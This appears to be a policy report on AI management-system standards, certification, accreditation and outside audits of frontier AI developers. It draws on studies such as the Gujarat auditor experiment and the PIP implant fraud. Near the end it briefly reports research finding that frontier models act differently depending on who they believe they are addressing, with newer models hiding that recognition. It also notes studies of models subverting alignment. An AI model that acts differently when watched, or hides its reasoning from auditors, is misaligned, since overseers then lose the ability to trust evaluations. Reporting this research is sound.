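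Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under air pollution law, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Because facilities chose whether to get certified, the study first estimated how likely each one was to do so, mainly from its violations, inspections and emissions in 1995 and 1996, its size, and the education of people living nearby. It then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unmeasured factors that might influence both.

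The first step showed that selection was a problem, because facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. Their predicted probability of joining was about 1.8%, compared with 1% for facilities that had always complied and those that never had.

In the second step, certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which the authors put at about 25 days a year. The effect was slightly smaller, 6.5 points, among facilities with spotless records, as one would expect if they had less to correct.

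The estimate depends heavily on the correction for facilities' reasons for joining. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and the others 12.5%, a gap of only about one percentage point. To help separate the effect of certification from the reasons for joining, they assumed that a facility's emissions affected its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They argued that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than limit the amount emitted. The assumption is reasonable but debatable, because a plant with high emissions may also have more equipment that can fall out of compliance. Timing is another difficulty, because a facility certified late in 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, including months before it had the certificate.

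Guler and colleagues reviewed research on the effects of ISO 9001 and found mixed results. Some studies linked certification to better supplier relations and overall quality, while others found no improvement in customer satisfaction or operational performance. One found no gain in foreign sales, although winning customers abroad was a main reason to certify.

Environmental programmes have mixed results too. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of 316 American electronics facilities in which ISO 14001 was associated with lower toxic emissions. But members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, did not appear to reduce their emissions as a result of it, even though it also requires an environmental management system. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better because of its outside audits, though they admit they have no direct evidence of why it worked.

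National law may explain some of the disagreement. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's regulations are. In the American study, firms had detailed rules to comply with and inspectors recorded violations. The authors did not claim that the standard would work under weaker rules.

### Certifying without implementing

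If a customer asks for a certificate, the easiest response is to do just enough to get one. Staff write the manual, tidy the records before each audit, and otherwise work as before. Organisation theorists call this decoupling, meaning that the formal practice exists mainly to satisfy outsiders and has little connection with the technical work.

For this reason, Guler and colleagues limited their claims to certificates. They expected more certification in countries with more expertise in production and quality, which they measured by technical publications, but found no clear effect in their main model. They suggest decoupling as one possible explanation, since a firm needs less expertise to pass an audit than to improve its production.

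If decoupling is common, an average effect such as 25 days a year may combine a larger improvement at some plants with none at others, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell the two kinds of plant apart.

Auditors should catch the difference, but Berliner and Prakash mention anecdotal evidence that auditors rarely fail the firms that pay them. Pressure from buyers doesn't necessarily help either. A buyer who wants reliable parts will discover a sham quality system when the parts turn out to be faulty, but one who only wants protection from bad publicity may be content with the certificate.

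### Who would demand a certificate from a frontier developer?

Buyers have less bargaining power in the frontier AI market than in the market for car parts. The carmaker could choose among many suppliers, and each supplier needed the carmaker more than the carmaker needed it. Guler and colleagues argue more generally that a buyer can impose a practice when it has more bargaining power than the seller. In frontier AI, a handful of developers sell to a very large number of customers, few of which could threaten a developer's revenue by leaving.

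Companies that buy access to models are the closest equivalent to the carmaker. Acting together, or through standard purchasing terms, they could probably make some certificates routine, including ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. But they would most likely ask about the risks they bear, such as leaks of their data or unreliable answers. A bank, for example, has good reason to check how a developer stores the bank's documents, but it would bear only a tiny part of the harm if the same model helped someone build a biological weapon. And a company that downloads an openly released model may have no contract with the developer in which to set conditions.

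Cloud companies have more power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models to their customers and could require a certificate before doing so. But all three also build models, so they would be writing rules for their competitors, and in some cases for companies they have invested in. Their incentives to set and enforce a demanding condition are therefore mixed.

Insurers could require a certificate before they cover a developer, or charge certified developers less. This works best where insurers can learn from many past claims whether certified firms cost less to insure, and there are no past claims for catastrophic harm from AI. An insurer also loses no more than its policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a thousand times.

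That leaves governments, the most plausible candidates. They are large customers, and unlike a bank or an insurer, they answer for harm to the public. There is also a precedent. Guler and colleagues report that in the mid-1990s several US federal bodies, including NASA, the defence and energy departments, and the regulators of medicines and aviation, decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers. If governments put the same requirement into their purchasing rules, developers would have a reason to meet it once for all of them, without a treaty. But a small country could not do much alone, and a large one may hesitate to exclude a domestic developer whose models its armed forces want.

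Berliner and Prakash's argument also suggests that developers would gain most from a certificate when foreign customers do not trust their home regulators. A Chinese developer selling to European companies might value one more than a developer already under close supervision in Europe. But a certificate helps only if the customers trust the auditor more than they trust the regulator.

Competition could then help spread certification. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so if one won contracts by holding a certificate, the others would have a strong reason to get one too. They would have the same reason to choose the easiest certificate that buyers accept.

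### Average compliance and rare disasters

If a certificate did for AI developers what Potoski and Prakash found for American factories, it would probably help most with duties that a company accepts and then neglects. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. A late incident report would be another example. A management system assigns such tasks to someone and checks that they get done. Potoski and Prakash think this is how ISO 14001 reduces violations that arise from ignorance, while the outside audit discourages deliberate ones.

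The American study's results may not extend to catastrophes. Its outcome measure included breaches of a permit's procedural requirements as well as of pollution rules, and a company can get better at keeping records without becoming less likely to have an explosion. The two may be connected, since a plant that neglects its paperwork may also neglect its equipment, but the study did not test this.

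A study of that size could not have done so either. Even if none of the 151 certified facilities had a major accident in two years, those 302 facility-years would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one accident per hundred facility-years. That rate would be intolerable for a technology that could cause mass casualties. If the true rate for uncertified facilities were one accident per ten thousand facility-years, researchers would need roughly half a million facility-years in each group to have a good chance of detecting that certification had halved it.

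There are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers, and their models change every few months. Researchers would therefore have to judge a certificate's effect on catastrophic risk by intermediate outcomes rather than by counting catastrophes. For example, they could study whether certified developers find dangerous capabilities before release more often than others do, or how long they take to fix a safeguard after someone has bypassed it.

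## Can frontier risk management be written into a certifiable standard?

Most of the risk management process can be written into a certifiable standard, and ISO and IEC have already done this for much of it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, and several AI companies are certified under it. But each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so a foreign government can't learn from a certificate how dangerous a model the holder would be willing to release.

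The text itself has spread across borders easily, without a treaty on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the international standard. In Europe, the standards body CEN approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026, according to a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. CEN's internal rules oblige standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, to make it a national standard, with a deadline of September.

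### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard. Under clause 4, on scope, the organisation considers its circumstances, such as the law, its contracts and its competitors, and works out what regulators, customers and others require of it. It then decides which activities its AI management system will cover and records that scope, which may include only part of the company.

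Clause 5 deals with leadership. Top management adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Management also provides resources and gives someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on how well it works.

The most important decisions fall under clause 6, on planning. The company sets "AI risk criteria" that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. In its risk assessment, it estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, their likelihood, then compares the result with its criteria. The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. A separate impact assessment covers what the system could do to people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

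The company then chooses controls, which are measures that contain or reduce a risk. An annex lists 38, such as recording where data came from, logging events while a system is in use, and planning how to tell users about incidents. The company can leave out any it considers unnecessary and add its own, but it must justify its choices in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

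Clauses 7 and 8 require the company to have competent staff, control its documents and carry out these plans. The company repeats its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Under clause 9 it measures performance and runs internal audits, with auditors chosen for impartiality, and top management reviews the results. Under clause 10 it corrects failures, looks for their causes and checks that the correction worked.

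Several of these elements would be useful at a frontier developer. The guidance on controls recommends release criteria, sign-offs before deployment, and a confidential or anonymous channel for staff to report concerns without reprisals. The incident controls are weaker. They call for a plan for informing users but leave the company to determine what it is obliged to report to anyone else, so a government would receive an incident report only if some other rule required it. The requirements do not single out biological weapons or cyberattacks, or set rules for elicitation.

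### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor found that the management system, within its stated scope, conforms to the standard. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that it had obtained one from Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Anthropic described the certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not say that Schellman had judged the policy's thresholds, and the standard has no benchmark for judging them.

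The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system" and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but gives no scope. A foreign regulator needs to know the scope because a system that covers products on sale may not cover a model that the company is still training or using only internally, where some of the most serious risks could arise.

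Other certificates differ in scope. One of Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Another covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*). IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*).

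CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified. OpenAI's inclusion is doubtful. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists audits against information security and privacy standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not mention the standard either. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate since July, or CEPA may have been thinking of Microsoft's certificate. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not on CEPA's list, but that is weak evidence that they have no certificates. A certificate for Google Cloud does not necessarily cover Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models.

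A company can also change its thresholds while it holds a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan changes to its management system but does not stop the company from accepting more risk.

### Two companies, one audit

Suppose two companies have trained equally capable models and tested them in the same way. Novices who use either model complete 30% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen, while novices with only a search engine complete 15%. The first company refuses to release any model that gives novices a measurable advantage over a search engine, so it withholds its model. The second withholds a model only if novices can complete the whole task with it, so it releases a model that is just as dangerous.

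Both apply for a certificate. The table shows what an auditor could and could not object to under the main clauses of the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

| Clause | The auditor could object that the company | The auditor could not object that the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 Scope | has not documented the boundary, or ignored its legal duties in drawing it | has certified only some of its products |
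| 5.2 Policy | makes no commitment to meet applicable requirements | tolerates more risk than its rivals |
| 6.1.1 Risk criteria | has nothing that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk | has set the limit too high |
| 6.1.2 Risk assessment | uses a method that gives different answers each time, or ignores harm to society | uses a different method from another company |
| 6.1.3 Risk treatment | has no manager's approval for the remaining risk | has a manager who accepted a risk that others would refuse |
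| 6.1.4 Impact assessment | overlooked a foreseeable misuse, such as weapons | considered that misuse and went ahead |
| 8.2 Repeat assessment | made a significant change to its model without assessing the risks again | reached the same decision as before |
| 10.2 Correction | broke its own limit and did nothing about the cause | has a limit that allowed the release |

If both companies keep good records and follow their own rules, both pass.

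The word "valid" in clause 6.1.2 probably gives an auditor the most discretion. If the second company had used careless prompts and measured 15% where a serious attempt would have found 30%, an auditor could argue that the result was not valid. But the auditor would need to know what a serious attempt looks like, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers certifiers' competence.

The stricter company is also more likely to fail its audit. If it releases a model with which novices complete 18% of the steps, it has broken its own rule and the auditor must record a nonconformity, while its rival can release the 30% model and still comply. A company that cares mainly about keeping its certificate therefore has a reason to set loose limits, unless customers or governments read the limits as well as the certificate. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive by fining companies that break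 their own frameworks.

This design is defensible because the same standard has to work for a hospital that buys scheduling software and for a frontier developer, and no single limit would suit both. Even a bad threshold is easier to challenge once someone has written it down and a named manager has approved it. Under clause 6.1.1, an auditor might also have objected to the frameworks without capability thresholds, such as Cohere's, unless the companies could show some other criterion.

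The law could also supply the missing threshold. If a country prohibited the release of any model that raised novices' success rate above 20%, that limit would become an applicable requirement, and both companies' policies would have to include a commitment to meet it. The second company could no longer pass by citing its own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore help spread a threshold across borders if governments agreed on one first.

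### What safety frameworks and older standards lack

Other standards go into more detail on how to judge a risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares several of them with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It draws mainly on ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It also uses ISO 14971, on medical devices, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, on writing about safety in standards. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers a whole management system, and risk management is only one part of it.

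The two kinds of document have a similar overall structure. Under either, a company makes someone responsible for risk, decides what it will not accept, analyses its risks, compares them with its criteria, takes measures and later reviews the arrangement. The standards also call for the company to show that the arrangement is improving.

The largest gap concerns thresholds. Under the standards, a company judges a risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. The frameworks set capability thresholds but rarely explain how a test result translates into severity or likelihood, so it is unclear whether a company's second tier for biological weapons represents as much risk as its second tier for cyberattacks. In aviation, by contrast, the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

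Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards tie thresholds to severity and likelihood and require companies to justify those thresholds. An auditor could check whether a company had done this, but the figures would be much less reliable than aviation's because there is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate a rate. The aviation figure also comes from the US regulator's guidance, so a government chose the acceptable level, whereas ISO 31000 does not set one.

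The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers. A developer that tests only for the risks on its list could miss one that nobody thought to include. Under ISO 31000, by contrast, a company searches for sources of risk, possible events and consequences, and considers the limits of its knowledge. Meta's framework goes further than most, with threat modelling (working through how different actors might cause a catastrophe) and workshops with outside experts.

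ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could affect the hazards. This rule would suit an industry in which each model resembles the last. Anthropic and Meta also compare new models with existing ones to decide which tests to run or how far to take them, but it is unclear from their frameworks whether they examine the differences as carefully as the standard requires.

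The standards also have gaps. Several frameworks begin with quick checks that trigger a deeper assessment if they find warning signs, a practice that general standards rarely describe. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and supporting software that users are likely to add later. The frameworks are also more specific than the standards about outside stress tests, staged release and filters against misuse, and some include procedures for reporting serious incidents. ISO/IEC 23894 contains little of this because it was written for narrower AI systems, each with a known application.

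In ISO's vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the company's criteria, whereas in frontier AI an "evaluation" is a test of a model. If a law or contract required an "evaluation" without defining it, a developer and a regulator in another country could expect different documents.

The comparison covers only what companies publish, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may do more internally. Its criticisms are similar to those of Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks for SaferAI. Three of the comparison's 23 authors also work at SaferAI, so the similarity is not entirely independent confirmation.

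### A practice that did transfer

Frontier AI has adopted other industries' ways of allocating responsibility more easily than their thresholds. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assign four responsibilities for severe, or "systemic", risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For a new model, the head of research might own the risk, a central safety team might support and monitor that person's work, auditors might check both, and a board committee might oversee them all. Developers describe this allocation in their safety frameworks.

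They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The computing power requirement matters because a safety team cannot test a large model properly without it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk, notes that the commitment's measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. They closely resemble the "three lines" model used in banking, which assigns risk-taking, monitoring and auditing to different people.

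It transferred well because it doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model. A board committee can oversee the risk of biological misuse much as it oversees the risk of bad loans, and an auditor can check names, budgets and reporting lines without running any tests. Commitment 8 is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which requires top management to assign authority for only two tasks and lets the company decide the other roles according to its needs. A certificate could therefore serve as partial evidence that a developer meets the commitment.

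American companies have accepted a management practice by signing a European document, the Code. It is harder to tell how fully they have carried it out. Fifteen months after the Code was published, the European Commission still thought the four responsibilities needed clarification more than any other part of the commitment, and its report includes a detailed checklist for them.

### Europe's own standards

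A harmonised standard would have a stronger legal effect than the Code, because a company that followed it would have the presumption of conformity. The AI Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

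EN 18286 supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, above all Article 17, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* gives hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A company that builds recruitment software on a frontier model can use EN 18286 for the software, but complying with the standard creates no presumption that the model's developer has met its own duties on systemic risk.

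ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard too, but it is not a substitute for EN 18286. CEPA describes the two as overlapping but not interchangeable, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general, while EN 18286 covers specific legal duties. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

A second European standard, on risk management, is still a draft. According to its opening pages, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is explicitly not for managing risks to the organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company identifies the risks that affect its own AI objectives, although it must then consider the consequences for others.

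However, the two treat acceptable risk alike. The European draft requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also consider the system's intended purpose when setting these criteria. That is practical for recruitment software, but a frontier model has no single purpose, so its developer would have to consider an almost unlimited range of uses.

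The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after its deadline of 12 February 2025. The catalogue lists its publication date as 30 March 2027. In the meantime, the EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The AI Act allows for one and lets developers rely on the Code until it exists, but it is unclear whether the European Commission has formally requested it. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reported that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were adding terms for advanced AI to their vocabulary standard, and that the engineering association IEEE was working on criteria for evaluating large language models. Both could support a standard for frontier risk, but neither would set out how developers should manage that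 risk.

On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Private standards bodies write these standards, and the presumption of conformity gives them legal weight, so the public has an interest in knowing who drafted them.

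Roberts and Ziosi found the same problem in international standards, where little public information exists on who proposes or drafts them. Some of their interviewees said large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so a company can influence more than one vote this way. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. But OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were said to be largely absent. A frontier standard could therefore reflect the views of big technology companies while missing those of some frontier developers.

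### Are standards too slow?

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May 2025, an average of about five months apart. At that pace, between three and seven new generations would appear while a committee wrote a single standard. Companies choose their own version numbers, and some releases are bigger steps than others, but new generations would still appear faster than standards if only every second release counted. If a committee chose a set of biology questions at the start of drafting, every new model might pass that test by the time the standard was published.

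Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where experts largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. They interviewed 50 people, including people who write standards, people in government and business who use them, and members of competing organisations.

The proposal depends on a distinction between standards and specifications. A standard for a shipping container can give all the dimensions and strength requirements a manufacturer needs to build and test one. A standard for advanced AI cannot be as complete, because the methods change too quickly. It could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and leave the tasks and scoring to a separate specification. MLCommons, an industry consortium, already produces safety benchmarks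 that a developer could use for part of such a test.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was for new organisations to replace ISO, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force overtook it in internet standards. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, whereas an AI developer gains no such benefit when its competitors manage risk the same way. Safety standards need outside pressure, and the formal bodies already have ties to regulators and certifiers. The other alternative was for ISO to work faster. It has a procedure for approving specifications written elsewhere, but this is still slow for AI, and it involves less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the text they want.

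The case study was fairness in language models, which is not presented as representative of every issue. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise internationally because laws differ between countries. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom. Thresholds for catastrophic risk are hard to standardise for a similar reason, since they also depend on what a society will tolerate. Methods for testing whether a model helps with a pathogen may be easier to agree on, so the argument about values applies to them less than the argument about speed does.

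One reply to the speed problem is that process standards age slowly. For example, the requirement that a manager accept the remaining risk applied as well to the models of 2023 as it does to those of 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a new assessment when significant changes occur, so a developer's process can keep up with its models without changes to the standard. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees preferred certifying organisations rather than models because a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after issue. But ISO/IEC 42001 has lasted partly because it is so general. A standard that specified more about frontier risks would be more useful to a foreign regulator but would need replacing sooner.

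Citing documents that can be revised faster than the standard itself could solve part of this problem, and ISO's drafting rules already allow this. If a standard cites a document by date, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies. A frontier standard could cite a set of test methods without a date, and every certified developer would have to use each new version once it came out.

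The drawback is that whoever edits the test methods could tighten or loosen the standard without going through ISO's consensus procedure. Two certificates issued a few months apart could also mean different things, so each would need to state which version of the methods the auditor used. And if the methods came from a consortium of developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, the companies would be writing the tests used to certify them.

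AI safety institutes would be more independent authors of standards. But in 2025, Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes appeared to have weak relationships with the formal standards bodies, while MLCommons and another consortium, the Partnership on AI, already had liaisons to the ISO and IEC committees on AI. Unless governments involve their institutes in those committees, industry is likely to write more of the detail.

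## Who would audit a frontier developer, and why should another country believe the audit?

Two kinds of organisation could audit a frontier developer. Certification bodies such as Schellman check how a company manages its AI, and are themselves accredited under an international system. Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know much more about testing dangerous models, but no comparable system exists for accrediting them. A foreign government can therefore judge fairly easily whether to believe an audit of a developer's procedures, but it has much less basis for judging whether the model is dangerous.

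### Behind one certificate

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows how accreditation works. Schellman audited Anthropic, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate ANAB.

Schellman has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Its auditors first check whether the client's documents are in order, then whether staff follow them. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, and auditors return at least once a year while it lasts. Schellman may not sell advice on setting up management systems.

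ANAB works under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Its assessors read a sample of the certifier's files and accompany some audits to watch the auditors at work. Peer evaluators from other accreditation bodies then examine ANAB's procedures, observe its assessors and report to the other members, who decide whether to recognise its accreditations. These evaluations normally take place every four years. In much of the world, a regional group such as European co-operation for Accreditation organises them, and the global organisation evaluates the regional group.

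In the January 2026 merger, that organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over ILAC's arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF's arrangement for certification bodies.

An official in Japan who receives Anthropic's certificate may never have heard of Schellman, but Japan's accreditation body belongs to the same arrangement as ANAB, which is some reason to think that ANAB chooses its certifiers carefully. However, each body in the chain examines only a sample of the work below it, and nobody above Schellman audits Anthropic again, so the official would probably never find out if Schellman missed something.

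Certification bodies also pay for their own accreditation, which gives accreditation bodies a financial reason to keep them as customers. EU law deals with this by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete. The United States has several accreditation bodies, and a certification body that finds one too strict can apply to another.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It requires the people who plan, carry out and review an audit to understand AI, including how organisations develop it and assess its risks and impacts. It also covers how long an audit should take. Anthropic obtained its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so ANAB must have accredited Schellman for the work on some other basis, probably the general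 standard and ANAB's own rules.

The international arrangement recognises accreditation bodies field by field, so recognition for quality management does not automatically extend to AI. The arrangement may not cover ISO/IEC 42006 yet, so a regulator would need to check the scope of both ANAB's recognition and the certificate. Even if the arrangement does cover the standard, an auditor can meet it without knowing how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

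### When the audited firm pays

An auditor who hopes to be hired again by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Berliner and Prakash had only anecdotal evidence of this for ISO 14001, but there is good experimental evidence from India.

The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to have yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reformed scheme. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old one.

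| | Old scheme | Reformed scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements |
| Who checked the readings | Usually nobody | A second team, which measured again at a random sample of plants |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year |

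The researchers also measured emissions themselves to check the auditors' reports. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

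The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant for severe violations, which gave the plants a reason to care about an honest report.

Parts of the Gujarat package would suit frontier AI better than others. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests. Random assignment would achieve less, because perhaps only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model properly, and several already work for more than one developer. Repeat tests would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney again. When two tests of a model conflict, it is harder to tell which is right, which is a problem of evaluation reliability.

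### Eight announced visits

An accredited or officially designated auditor can still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the kettle example, was PIP's notified body under the EU's medical device rules, responsible for assessing the company's quality system and the design of the implants.

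According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

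The Court held that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. On this reading, TÜV Rheinland could roughly meet its legal duties and still certify a dangerous product.

The EU tightened the rules in two steps. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits and brought experts from other member states into the assessment of notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples from production during them. It also required national and European experts to assess a notified body jointly as part of its designation. Too few bodies qualified under the stricter rules to re-certify every device on time, so in 2023 the EU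 extended the deadlines for many devices to 2027 or 2028.

A frontier developer could deceive an auditor in much the same way, by supplying a version of a model with extra safeguards or by keeping the most capable version out of scope. Unlike TÜV Rheinland, an AI auditor also has to inspect a product that may itself respond to the inspection. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they are told they are talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Older models' reasoning sometimes revealed that they had recognised the person, but this sign has disappeared in newer models.

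### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump called the two-page voluntary accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

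The signatories committed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
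4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everybody involved, including the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This closely resembles the "three lines" model behind Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, but adds an outside auditor. Companies that signed both texts therefore have similar management structures to describe in Washington and Brussels.

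The accord contained no dates, but the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies on 3 December. The companies will form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day.

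The order is awkward because an auditor hired at the end of December would have to wait another month for the standards for judging the controls. Those standards will also be the companies' own. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Who the auditors are and what they see

Anthropic and OpenAI have named outside evaluators. It is still unclear who will audit the other four companies.

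Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic, and expertise in how evaluations go wrong. Accenture has had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business clients, so a foreign regulator would want to know how the two companies keep that work separate from the evaluation.

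OpenAI's evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, sets out protocols for working on site, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Access varies by project. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment during training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

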